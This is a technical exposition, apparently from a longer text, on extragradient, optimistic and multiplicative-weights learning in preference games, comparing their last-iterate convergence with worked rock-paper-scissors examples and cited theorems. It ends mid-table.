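π̂ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η(Pπₜ)(y)),

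πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η(Pπ̂ₜ)(y)).

Both lines start from πₜ. The second line uses the payoffs that responses would earn against the trial policy.

The running example starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1. The trial step is the mirror descent step computed earlier and gives about (0.473, 0.347, 0.180). Against that policy, rock earns 0.417, paper 0.647 and scissors 0.437. Against the starting policy, they earned 0.45, 0.65 and 0.40. Rock now does worse and scissors does better because the trial policy plays more paper. The actual update goes back to the starting point and uses the new payoffs, which gives (0.462, 0.349, 0.189).

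| | KL divergence from uniform | duality gap |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.0702 | 0.300 |
| after a mirror descent step | 0.0754 | 0.293 |
| after an extragradient step | 0.0653 | 0.274 |

The inward pull is the gap between what the equilibrium policy and the current policy earn against the trial policy. The equilibrium policy earns exactly 1/2, while the current policy earns only 0.4896 because the trial policy has moved towards responses that beat the current policy. This gap of 0.0104 pulls the policy inward because the update rewards responses that do well against the trial policy, and on average those are the ones the current policy plays too rarely. The outward drift, which comes from the spread of the payoffs, is 0.0055, so the KL divergence falls by 0.0049.

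Near the uniform policy, the game behaves like xy with a step size of η/√12, so each extragradient step multiplies the KL divergence by about 1 − η²/12 + η⁴/144, which is 0.92 at η = 1. At this η, mirror descent completes one full circuit in 22 steps, and the divergence grows sixfold. Over the same 22 steps, extragradient updates reduce the divergence to about a sixth of its starting value.

### Why the divergence falls in every preference game

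For multiplicative weights, the change in divergence has an exact formula. The previous section derived an identity for how the KL divergence from a fixed policy changes in one update. Applying it to the trial step and to the real step, and eliminating the two normalizing constants, gives

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) − KL(π*, πₜ) = −η(π*ᵀPπ̂ₜ − 1/2) + η(πₜ₊₁ − π̂ₜ)ᵀP(π̂ₜ − πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁, π̂ₜ) − KL(π̂ₜ, πₜ).

In the rock-paper-scissors step, the four terms have these values:

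| term | meaning | value |
|---|---|---|
| −η(π*ᵀPπ̂ₜ − 1/2) | how much the equilibrium policy wins against the trial policy | 0 |
| η(πₜ₊₁ − π̂ₜ)ᵀP(π̂ₜ − πₜ) | error from the change in payoffs between πₜ and π̂ₜ | +0.00067 |
| −KL(πₜ₊₁, π̂ₜ) | distance from the trial policy to the new policy | −0.00034 |
| −KL(π̂ₜ, πₜ) | length of the trial step | −0.00523 |

The first term is never positive, because an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any policy, including the trial one. In more general games, monotonicity guarantees this. A game is monotone if (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0 for any two points z and z′. Since neither player gains by leaving the equilibrium z*, monotonicity implies that F(ẑ)·(ẑ − z*) ≥ 0, so a step against the gradient at the trial point never points away from equilibrium. Convex-concave games are monotone. Matrix games are the borderline case, because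 the product in the definition is always exactly zero.

Only the second term can be positive, and it is bounded by the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the payoffs change when the policies change. Let b be the total absolute change in probability from πₜ to π̂ₜ, and a the total from π̂ₜ to πₜ₊₁. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of P leaves numbers between −1/2 and 1/2, so moving from πₜ to π̂ₜ changes any response's payoff by at most b/2. So L is at most 1/2 in a preference game, and the second term is at most ηLab.

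By Pinsker's inequality, the last two terms together are at most −a²/2 − b²/2. Since ηLab is never more than a²/2 + η²L²b²/2, adding everything up leaves

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*, πₜ) − ½(1 − η²L²)b².

The divergence therefore falls whenever η is below 1/L and the trial step moves the iterate. With KL divergence, any step size below 2 works in a preference game, however many responses there are. In the Euclidean version of extragradient, the safe step size can shrink as the number of responses grows, because the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix (after subtracting 1/2 from each entry), which can grow in proportion to the number of responses.

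Plain mirror descent lacks this cancellation because the second term in its version of the formula contains the whole payoff vector Pπₜ instead of the difference P(π̂ₜ − πₜ). That term is therefore of order η², which is large enough to outweigh the negative term when the equilibrium is interior. With the trial step, a is of order η² and b is of order η, so the error term shrinks to order η⁴ while the inward term stays at order η².

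### From a falling divergence to a converging policy

Nemirovski's guarantee concerned the average. It follows from the same formula if any fixed policy p takes the place of π*. For η up to 2, the last three terms add up to at most zero, so

η(pᵀPπ̂ₜ − 1/2) ≤ KL(p, πₜ) − KL(p, πₜ₊₁).

Summing over T rounds from a uniform start shows that no policy beats the average of the trial policies by more than (log n)/(ηT), where n is the number of responses. At η = 2, the duality gap of that average is at most (log n)/T. With three responses and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.00011, compared with 0.015 for mirror descent.

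Proving convergence of the last iterate rather than the average takes a further argument, because the divergence could keep falling and still level off above zero. The total decrease over the run cannot exceed the initial divergence, so if η is below 1/L, the squares of the trial steps have a finite sum and the trial steps shrink to zero. Any policy that the learner keeps returning to is therefore unchanged by the trial step.

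If the equilibrium π* is interior, such a policy must also be an equilibrium. The divergence from π* never rises, so every probability stays above a fixed positive level and the policy has full support. A multiplicative update leaves a policy with full support unchanged only if all responses have equal payoffs against it, which makes it an equilibrium. The divergence from this equilibrium also never rises, and it comes arbitrarily close to zero, so it tends to zero and the learner's policy converges to this equilibrium.

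An equilibrium that leaves some responses out needs more care, because multiplicative weights can never revive a response with probability zero and therefore also stands still at pure policies that are easy to beat. Suppose the equilibrium is unique. Then by a standard result on zero-sum games, every unused response strictly loses to it. Two facts rule out a wrong limit:

- The limit policy uses every response in the equilibrium, since the divergence from π* would otherwise be infinite. All the responses it uses earn exactly 1/2 against it, so π* also earns exactly 1/2. That would be impossible if the limit put any weight on responses that lose to π*.
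- The limit therefore uses exactly the same responses as π*. Moving a small distance from π* towards the limit keeps those responses at 1/2 and the others below it, which would produce a second equilibrium unless the limit is π* itself.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues, who call the method optimistic mirror descent, prove last-iterate convergence for a much wider class of problems and for other divergences. Their theorem has four conditions:

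- The problem is coherent, which means that its equilibria are exactly the points x* for which F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 at every x.
- F is Lipschitz continuous with constant L.
- The learner receives exact gradients.
- The step sizes stay above some positive number and below K/L, where K measures how strongly the divergence penalizes movement. For the KL divergence, K = 1.

Under these conditions, the divergence from equilibrium never increases between steps and converges to zero. The result covers all matrix games, including those with an interior equilibrium in which mirror descent fails. The requirement that gradients be exact matters in practice because one bad estimate can move the learner away from equilibrium.

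The proof uses monotonicity only for pairs of points that include an equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2023) applies this to regret matching⁺, the family of algorithms behind the strongest poker programs. Its update field is not monotone, but it satisfies this weaker condition. In a game with three actions per player, three versions without a trial step still had a duality gap of around 0.1 after 100,000 iterations. A version with a trial step provably converges. The weaker condition does not generally guarantee that the strategies themselves converge, as well as their duality gap, so proving this took a separate argument about the geometry of the limit points.

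Mertikopoulos and colleagues also tested the trial step on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces synthetic data and a second tries to distinguish it from real data. On a target of 16 separate clusters, the standard optimizers Adam and RMSprop kept oscillating or lost some of the clusters over 20,000 iterations. With a trial step, both learned the target more reliably. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, adding a trial step to Adam also improved its average score over eight runs after an initial warm-up period. The theorem does not explain these results, because the games are not convex-concave and nobody has shown them to be coherent, but the results do show that the trial step can reduce cycling in neural networks.

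### How long should the trial step be?

The two steps need not have the same size. In the game xy, a trial step of size γ followed by a real step of size η multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ηγ)² + η².

The outward drift depends only on η, while the inward pull grows with the trial step γ. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for γ = 0.1, 0.82 for γ = 1, and 0.26 for γ = 5.

*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to multiplicative weights. The trial step is so large that each player's trial policy is close to a best response to the opponent's current policy. The last iterate converges if the equilibrium is unique, η is small enough and the product of the two step sizes is below 1. The paper compares the method with optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which is related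 to extragradient but computes only one gradient per step. On randomly generated games, the method was on average ten times as fast as OMWU when the games were small and hundreds of times as fast when they were larger.

With a payoff table, computing a near-best response takes one multiplication by the matrix and one exponential. For a language model, it can take about as long as a training run, so these speedups are weak evidence about that case. Training could still use a trial step somewhat longer than the real one, and the formula for xy suggests that this may help when the real step has to be small.

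### What the trial step costs

Both players have to take the trial step. In a matrix game, a player's gradient depends only on the opponent's strategy, so a player who looks ahead alone measures the same gradient twice. Suppose only the second player in the game xy moves to a trial point. Then

x′ = x − η(y + ηx), y′ = y + ηx,

which is the alternating update from the previous section with the second player going first. It circles on an ellipse without converging. Both trial steps together supply the inward pull in both coordinates.

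This coordination takes no extra work in a preference game. Identical learners take identical trial steps, so one learner can still play both sides. However, the learner must keep its current parameters while it evaluates the trial policy, which requires a second copy of whatever the update changes.

The extragradient method can lose mirror descent's no-regret guarantee against an uncooperative opponent. In ordinary repeated play, a learner sees gradients only for the strategies that it and its opponent play, so it needs one round for the trial step and another for the real one. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis, 2020) shows how an opponent can exploit this. The payoff is again xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, and the learner starts at x = 0. The opponent plays y = 1 in even rounds, starting with round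 0, and y = 0 in odd rounds.

In each even round, the learner plays 0, sees a gradient of 1, and moves to the trial point −η. In the following odd round, it plays −η and sees a gradient of 0. It applies that gradient from the original point, so it returns to 0 and the gradient of 1 has no lasting effect. Its total loss is 0, while always playing −1 would have gained 1 in every even round, so its regret after T rounds is about T/2. Plain gradient descent with steps of 0.1 would reach −1 after ten even rounds, with a total regret of 5.5.

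This matters for a trader or a poker player facing real opponents, but much less when a single developer runs both sides to compute an equilibrium, because neither copy will exploit the other's trial steps.

The main drawback of extragradient in self-play is that each update needs a second gradient. For a language model, computing a gradient requires generating responses and having them judged, so an extragradient update takes roughly twice as much work as a mirror descent update. Optimistic updates avoid this by reusing the previous gradient, but they can diverge where extragradient converges. Feng and colleagues study unconstrained games whose payoff matrix changes periodically while the equilibrium stays the same. Extragradient computes both gradients with the current matrix and converges, but in one such game the optimistic update diverges because it reuses a gradient from the previous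 matrix.

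## Can one gradient per step do the same work?

Extragradient computes a gradient at the trial point, uses it for the real step and then discards it. The next update starts by computing a gradient at a nearby point, and this new gradient usually differs little from the discarded one. An optimistic update instead reuses the old gradient for the next trial step. This halves the number of gradients computed, and the last iterate still converges in a fixed game.

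### From extragradient to the optimistic update

Extragradient takes its trial step in round t with the gradient F(zₜ). Replace it with F(ẑₜ₋₁), the gradient at the previous trial point, which the learner already has:

ẑₜ = zₜ − ηF(ẑₜ₋₁),

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηF(ẑₜ).

Each round now needs only one new gradient, F(ẑₜ). Moving from one trial point to the next undoes the step with F(ẑₜ₋₁) and takes the step with F(ẑₜ) twice, once as the real step and once as the next trial step. The trial points therefore follow a rule of their own, and the hats can be dropped:

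zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − 2ηF(zₜ) + ηF(zₜ₋₁).

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) updates with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This equals F(zₜ) + (F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)), the current gradient plus its latest change. If the gradient changes by the same amount at the next step, this sum is the gradient at the next point, the gradient that the proximal point method uses.

The multiplicative-weights version, OMWU, applies the same combination to the payoffs. For a learner playing itself in a preference game,

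πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η(2Pπₜ − Pπₜ₋₁)(y)).

Each round, the update adds 2η times the latest payoff vector to the logits and subtracts η times the previous one. The logits therefore equal the running total that ordinary multiplicative weights would keep, plus η times the latest payoff vector, which serves as a guess at the next one.

De Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, trace OGDA to a 1980 paper by Popov. They credit Rakhlin and Sridharan with the general mirror descent form and a proof that it has no regret. An opponent cannot exploit an optimistic learner with the trick that works on extragradient, because the optimistic learner eventually counts every gradient with weight η.

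In the running example from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1, the learner has no earlier payoffs to compare with, so its first step is the multiplicative weights step computed earlier. The KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium rises to 0.0754 after this step, then falls to 0.0719 and 0.0657 over the next two. Near the equilibrium, each OMWU step multiplies the divergence by about 0.91 on average, while an extragradient step multiplies it by 0.92 and needs two gradients.

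### The first convergence theorems

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proved the first last-iterate result for OGDA in 2018, for games xᵀAy without constraints. As de Montbrun and Renault describe it, the theorem says that for any desired accuracy, some step size and some number of rounds bring the players that close to equilibrium. The proof tracks Δₜ = ‖Aᵀxₜ‖² + ‖Ayₜ‖², which is zero only at an equilibrium. If the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA is at most 1, the smallest positive one is μ, and η is below μ²/3, then

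Δₜ ≤ (1 − η²μ²)Δₜ₋₁ + 16η³Δ₀.

Iterating this bound leaves a remainder of up to 16ηΔ₀/μ². The inequality therefore shows that smaller steps bring the players closer to the equilibrium, but not that they reach it with a fixed step size.

Later papers removed the remainder, first for square invertible matrices and then more generally. De Montbrun and Renault give the exact rate for any matrix. OGDA converges from every starting point if η is below 1/(√3·σ), where σ is the largest singular value of A. For any larger η, it fails to converge from some starting points. If the game has more than one equilibrium, the players converge to the one closest to where they started.

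Daskalakis and Panageas (2019) gave the first result for strategies that are probabilities. They proved that OMWU converges in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium if the step size is small enough. Their proof has two stages. Far from equilibrium, the KL divergence falls in every step, by an amount of order η³ according to Fasoulakis and colleagues. Near equilibrium, the update behaves like a linear map whose eigenvalues all have absolute value below 1, so the players converge. The proof doesn't guarantee a speed, and OMWU can be extremely slow in some games.

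The uniqueness assumption is unnecessary when some equilibrium is interior. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves linear convergence in harmonic games for optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularized-leader, the family that includes multiplicative weights. In a harmonic game, a weighted sum of what the players would gain or lose by deviating alone is zero at every combination of actions. These games include every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The proof compares both methods with an implicit update, which brings the players closer to equilibrium at each step, and shows that small steps keep the approximation error too small to cancel this progress.

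### The cost on the game xy

On the game xy, an OGDA step with η up to 1/2 eventually multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) = 1 − η² − η⁴ − …

For an extragradient step the factor is 1 − η² + η⁴. With small steps the two factors are nearly equal, so OGDA makes about the same progress with half as many gradients. With larger steps the difference can be large. The table shows the distance from equilibrium after 40 gradient evaluations, starting from a distance of 1.

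| step size η | extragradient (20 updates) | OGDA (40 updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.00003 |
| 0.7 | 0.056 | diverges |

The result at η = 0.5 makes OGDA look better than it generally is, because xy has only one singular value and the step size can be tuned to it exactly. A larger unconstrained matrix game splits into independent copies of the game σxy, one for each singular value σ of its payoff matrix. The largest singular value limits the step size, and the smallest positive one determines how long convergence takes.

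Suppose the largest is 1 and the smallest is a small number s. Near its limit of η = 1/√3, OGDA reduces the squared distance in the slowest copy by a fraction of about s²/3 per gradient. Extragradient allows steps up to η = 1, which gives a reduction of about s² per update, or s²/2 per gradient. Extragradient is therefore about 1.5 times as fast per gradient when both methods take their largest steps, but OGDA is twice as fast when both use the same small step, so neither clearly needs fewer gradients in a fixed game.

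### When the payoffs change

The optimistic forecast assumes that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. Feng and colleagues construct a periodic game that violates this assumption. The payoff is x(y₁ − y₂) in odd rounds and −x(y₁ − y₂) in even rounds, but the equilibria in every round are the points where x = 0 and y₁ = y₂. They prove that OGDA can diverge exponentially at any step size, although it still converges from a few special starting points.

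The reason is easiest to see in the game xy with a sign that alternates each round. With small steps the players barely move between rounds, so each gradient is roughly the negative of the one before. Twice the current gradient minus the previous one is then about three times the current gradient, while the next gradient will point the opposite way. Subtracting the previous gradient was supposed to correct the step, but it makes the step longer because that gradient comes from a game with the opposite sign.

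Over two rounds, OGDA multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 + 3η² and plain gradient steps multiply it by 1 + η², so the optimistic correction is worse here than no correction. With extragradient, reversing the sign only reverses the direction of rotation, and two rounds multiply the distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 3% with OGDA and 1% with plain gradient steps, and shrinks by 1% with extragradient.

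The same argument covers any periodic sequence of unconstrained matrix games with a common equilibrium. Let σ now be the largest singular value among all the matrices in the sequence. An extragradient step with η below 1/σ never increases the distance from the equilibrium in any of the games, so the games can follow each other in any order without moving the players farther away. OGDA's state consists of the current and previous strategies. Its update would converge if repeated on any one game, but a step can temporarily move this combined state farther from the equilibrium, and these increases can accumulate if the game changes at the wrong moments.

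Feng and colleagues prove that both methods converge to an equilibrium of the limiting game if the payoff matrix approaches a limit and the total of all its deviations from that limit is finite, as it is when they shrink like 1/t^1.1. Extragradient needs only that the deviations go to zero, however slowly.

*Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the separation to games where the players' strategies are probabilities. Each player has two actions. If their actions differ, the first player wins 1 from the second in odd rounds and pays the second 1 in even rounds. In every round, the equilibrium is for both players to play each action half the time. With small steps, OMWU's KL divergence from this equilibrium goes to infinity unless the players start exactly there, so at least one of them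 comes arbitrarily close to never playing one of its actions.

Extragradient multiplicative weights converges in any periodic sequence of games that share a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, if the step size is small enough for the largest payoff matrix. It converges because each update reduces the KL divergence from an equilibrium of the current game, and that equilibrium is the same in every round. If the games have no common equilibrium, the updates have no single point to converge to. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with such games, extragradient settled into a cycle with the same period as the game, while OMWU still went to the boundary.

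Exact alternation is an artificial worst case, but a stored gradient in language-model training also comes from a somewhat different game, because successive batches contain different prompts. Optimistic training has to tolerate this mismatch.

### A trial step that is nearly a best response

The second gradient also lets extragradient use a separate size γ for its trial step, which OGDA cannot do. On xy, choosing γ = 1/η multiplies the squared distance by η² per update. The forward-looking best-response method of Fasoulakis and colleagues is mirror-prox with a large γ and a small η. The large γ makes the trial policy nearly a best response to the current policy, and the update then moves the current policy slightly towards policies that do well against the trial policy.

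In the limit of an exact best response, the KL identity for multiplicative weights shows why this works. The current policy earns 1/2 − gap/2 against the trial policy, while an equilibrium policy earns at least 1/2. Combined with Hoeffding's lemma, this gives

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*, πₜ) − η·gap/2 + η²/8.

The divergence therefore falls as long as the duality gap is above η/4. Below that level, the bound no longer guarantees progress, and the method may move away from the equilibrium again. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with η = 1, the best response is paper. One update gives about (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) and reduces the divergence from 0.0702 to 0.0009, whereas one extragradient update reduces it to 0.0653. But the best response is now rock, and the next update overcorrects, raising the divergence to 0.068.

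The original paper proved convergence but gave no overall rate. The large speedups it reported were over OMWU, which performs poorly in practice, so OGDA is a stronger baseline.

Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) give the rate and make that comparison in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*. They first prove that, for a fixed number of actions, the method reaches a duality gap of order η at a geometric rate. If the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough, the method then converges to it geometrically in a second phase, at a rate that depends on the game. The first proof requires a trial step γ of order 1/η² or larger, while the second requires γ below 1/η, so they propose reducing γ partway through the run.

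In the experiments, the method starts with exact best responses and switches to γ = 100 if the duality gap has not fallen for 200 iterations. On rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.1, the method got stuck at an accuracy of about 0.01 without the switch, but with it kept improving and was much faster than OGDA. This worked even though ηγ was 10, well outside the range the theorem covers, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but evidently not always necessary.

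The advantage depends on the type of game. The method with the switch also beat OGDA on larger versions of rock-paper-scissors, but the two were about equal on random games with 101 actions per player. With γ fixed throughout, OGDA was somewhat faster on random games and slower on games whose payoff matrices had low rank. The plots count iterations, and each iteration of the best-response method needs two payoff computations where OGDA needs one, so its advantage is smaller when measured in computation.

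## How fast does the last iterate converge, and when is it very slow?

Guarantees on how fast the last iterate converges can be uniform or instance-dependent. A uniform rate bounds the error after T steps by a single function of T for every game of a given size with payoffs in a fixed range. An instance-dependent rate has constants that vary from game to game. The same algorithm can have both, and the two can differ greatly. Extragradient converges linearly in a typical matrix game, meaning its error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but that factor can be so close to 1 that a run of realistic length makes almost no progress.

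### A rate that holds for every game

The game σxy has a parameter σ for how much is at stake. The players start at distance D from the equilibrium, and each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴. Convergence is therefore linear for every σ below 1/η. The size of the gradient, ‖F(z)‖, is σ times the distance. If the players may deviate only to strategies within D of equilibrium, the duality gap is between D and √2·D times this number. For η = 0.5 and D = 1, the gradient shrinks as follows:

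| σ | gradient at the start | after 100 steps | after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00003 | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

Which game converges slowest depends on the number of steps T. After T steps the gradient is about σD·exp(−Tη²σ²/2), which is largest at σ = 1/(η√T), where it equals 0.61·D/(η√T). Since the step size η must stay below 1/L, this worst case cannot be much below 0.6·LD/√T.

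Golowich and colleagues use many independent copies of this game to prove that, for some unconstrained matrix game, extragradient's last iterate has a gap of at least LD²/(k√(20T)), where k is the number of gradients per update (two for extragradient). The bound also applies to other methods that repeat one fixed update of this type. Shrinking the step size over time doesn't improve extragradient's order of convergence.

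The average of the trial points does better than the last iterate on the same games. Adding up the real steps gives z_T = z₀ − ηΣF(ẑₜ). If F is linear, the gradient at the average trial point equals the average of the gradients, (z₀ − z_T)/(ηT). Its norm is at most 2D/(ηT), because z₀ and z_T are both within D of the equilibrium. With D = 1 and η = 0.5, this bound is 0.0004 after 10,000 steps for any σ, while the last iterate's gradient norm is still 0.012 when σ = 0.02.

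Players in the slowest games had little to gain in the first place, so the lower bound is less alarming than it looks. With σ = 0.02, the gradient falls only from 0.02 to 0.012, but it was already small. In a bigger game with many singular values, the gap would probably fall quickly at first, as the directions with large singular values converge, and then slowly, as those with small ones remain.

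### Matching upper bounds

The 1/√T upper bound starts from the earlier convergence proof, in which the squared lengths of the trial steps have a finite sum. In the Euclidean version, each trial step has length η‖F(zₜ)‖, and the bound becomes

Σ‖F(zₜ)‖² ≤ D²/(η²(1 − η²L²)),

and the smallest gradient among T iterates is at most of order D/(η√T). In an unconstrained matrix game the gradient never grows from one step to the next, so the last gradient is also the smallest.

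For general convex-concave games, Golowich and colleagues could show only that the gradient grows very little, and they needed an extra assumption about the smoothness of its derivative. Gorbunov and colleagues later removed this assumption with a computer-aided proof, according to *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022).

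Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng solved the case where strategies must stay inside a convex set, as probabilities do. There the gradient need not vanish at equilibrium. If one response beats all others, the equilibrium policy always plays it, but the gradient still points out of the set because that response has a higher payoff than the others. So they measure only the part of the gradient along which the strategies could still move, which they call the tangent residual. It never increases under extragradient, while the duality gap can rise between steps even in simple matrix games. Their first proof was a computer-generated polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables, which they later simplified. For OGDA they needed a slightly modified residual, which they also found by computer search.

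Both methods have a last-iterate gap of order 1/√T with a constant step size on any convex strategy set. This matches the lower bound in its dependence on T, L and D. The result covers only the Euclidean versions, which project back onto the set after each step, and not multiplicative weights.

### Anchoring to the starting point

Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems with O(1/k^2) Rate*, recover the 1/T rate for the last iterate. They pull every step back towards the starting point, with a strength that fades over time:

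ẑₜ = zₜ + (z₀ − zₜ)/(t + 2) − ηF(zₜ),

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (z₀ − zₜ)/(t + 2) − ηF(ẑₜ).

With a step size that starts at 0.618/L and falls to about 0.437/L, the norm of the gradient after t steps is at most about 5.2·LD/(t + 1). No deterministic method that builds its iterates from past gradients can improve on the order of this bound. The lower bound for extragradient does not apply here because the strength of the pull changes at every step.

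In a linear game there is a simple reason why this works. Let M stand for one ordinary update and consider the slightly simpler anchored rule

zₜ₊₁ = z₀/(t + 2) + (1 − 1/(t + 2))·M(zₜ).

Suppose zₜ is the average of the first t + 1 points of an ordinary run, z₀, M(z₀) and so on. Since M is linear, M(zₜ) is the average of those points, each advanced one step. Mixing in z₀ with weight 1/(t + 2) then gives the average of the first t + 2 points. The anchored method's last iterate is therefore the running average of the unanchored method, and the only earlier point it has to store is z₀. In the game with σ = 0.02, this rule reduces the gradient to about 0.0001 after 10,000 steps, instead of 0.012.

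The proof for nonlinear games uses the quantity Aₜ‖F(zₜ)‖² + Bₜ·F(zₜ)·(zₜ − z₀), which Yoon and Ryu show never increases. Here Aₜ grows like t² and Bₜ like t. By monotonicity, the second term is at least −BₜD‖F(zₜ)‖. The gradient therefore cannot stay much larger than D/t, because the first term would eventually raise the total above its starting value.

Earlier anchored methods needed an inner loop at each step to get close to this rate. *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) credits Yoon and Ryu with the first explicit method that achieves it. Their theorem is for unconstrained strategies, so it does not directly cover a softmax policy. The pull towards the anchor resembles a KL penalty towards a reference policy, but it shrinks to zero, so the method still solves the original game.

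### Linear rates and the error bound behind them

In 2021, Wei and colleagues proved that OGDA converges linearly in every matrix game and that OMWU does so if the equilibrium is unique. Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Average-and Last-Iterate Lower Bounds for Optimistic Matrix Mirror-Prox*, trace the OGDA result to an error bound, a condition which says that strategies far from equilibrium must also violate the equilibrium conditions by a proportional amount. For a matrix game, one form of it is

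gap(z) ≥ c · (distance from z to the nearest equilibrium), for some c > 0.

The error bound holds because the gap is the largest of finitely many linear functions, one for each pair of replies, so it rises from zero with a positive slope in every direction that leaves the set of equilibria. The bound keeps the length of each step at least proportional to the distance from that set. Since each step reduces the squared distance by an amount proportional to the square of the step's length, the squared distance falls by a constant fraction, of order c², at every step.

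That fraction can be tiny. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, extragradient multiplicative weights with η = 1 halves the KL divergence from a nearby equilibrium about every 9 steps. If people prefer each winner only 51% of the time, c is 50 times smaller and halving takes about 21,000 steps. For OGDA, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng point out that the number of steps needed to shrink the error substantially may grow exponentially with the number of actions. For shorter runs, the uniform 1/√T bound is the stronger guarantee.

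The argument also depends on the flat faces of the probability simplex. Su and colleagues study quantum games, in which each player chooses a density matrix from a set with a curved boundary. In one fixed game with a unique equilibrium, OGDA's distance from equilibrium shrinks only as 4/(ηt), and its gap as 4/(η³t³). Near the curved boundary, each update reduces the error u by about (η/4)u², which is a smaller fraction of u as u shrinks. In another such game, a matrix version of OMWU also converges no faster than polynomially, whatever the fixed step size.

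A small change to an algorithm is sometimes enough to give it a linear rate. Cai and colleagues show that the extragradient version of regret matching⁺ has a best-iterate gap of order 1/√T. They also show that its last iterate converges linearly if the algorithm restarts each time the distance between consecutive iterates has halved.

### A two-by-two game that stalls OMWU

OMWU has no counterpart to OGDA's uniform 1/√T bound. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove that none can exist, using a game with two actions per player. The first player chooses a row and pays the second player the amount in the table, where δ is a small positive number. (The action names are only for illustration.)

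| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| risky | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, the first player chooses safe with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the second chooses left slightly less than half the time. For δ = 0.01, these probabilities are 99.0% and 49.5%.

Both players start by choosing each action half the time. Right gives the second player a much higher payoff than left, so the second player moves towards right, and the first player responds by moving towards safe. Once safe is more common than at equilibrium, left becomes better for the second player, but by at most δ per round, so the second player's logits move back slowly. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, closing a logit difference of 1 takes at least 1,000 rounds.

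During these rounds, right is still the more common choice, so safe keeps outperforming risky. The first player was already playing safe almost every time, but the difference between the logits of safe and risky keeps growing. By the time left reaches its equilibrium probability, the cumulative payoff advantage of safe is of order 1/(ηδ).

Risky now becomes the better choice, but each round can cancel only a bounded part of the advantage that safe has built up. The first player keeps choosing safe for roughly another 1/(ηδ) rounds, and the second player's probability of left rises well above 1/2. The first player would then gain a lot by switching to risky, so the duality gap is large again.

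By the theorem, for every small enough δ, the gap is above a fixed constant at some round later than a constant times 1/(ηδ). Shrinking δ makes that round arbitrarily late, so no bound on OMWU's last-iterate gap that depends only on T and the number of actions can hold in every game and go to zero as T grows. OMWU still converges in each of these games, in smaller and smaller cycles, and Wei and colleagues' linear rate still applies, but its constants get worse as δ shrinks. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of playing risky fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and Cai, Farina and colleagues used 1,000 digits of precision to track it.

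They trace the delay to a lack of forgetting. OMWU computes its policy from the sum of all past payoffs, without discounting old ones. OGDA stores only the strategies. Once its probability of playing safe reaches 1, further payoffs in favour of safe have no effect because the projection removes them, so the probability starts to fall soon after risky becomes better.

A comparison between two Euclidean methods supports this explanation. Optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with a squared Euclidean penalty, which the theorem also covers, is closely related to OGDA but keeps the running total, and it stalls on the same game. Poker research provides similar evidence. Regret matching, which keeps a running total, does much worse in large games than regret matching⁺, which corresponds to projected gradient steps, although the two have similar regret guarantees.

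The theorem assumes a fixed step size. Cai, Farina and colleagues conjecture that shrinking the step size would not help, because it would also slow the recovery. In their experiment with an adaptive step size, the cycles were smaller but took longer.

### The same delay in a preference game

The players in the two-by-two game have different actions, so it is not a preference game, but a small change to rock-paper-scissors produces the same delay. Suppose scissors beats paper only 51% of the time, and the other two results are still certain. In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Rock therefore has an equilibrium probability of about 1%, and paper and scissors have 49.5% each.

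With small steps, a multiplicative-weights learner that starts at the uniform policy initially stays close to the closed curve of constant KL divergence. Paper rises first and crowds out rock. The learner is then left with paper and scissors, whose payoffs differ by only 0.01, so it shifts slowly from one to the other. These are two points on the curve:

| | rock | paper | scissors | duality gap |
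|---|---|---|---|---|
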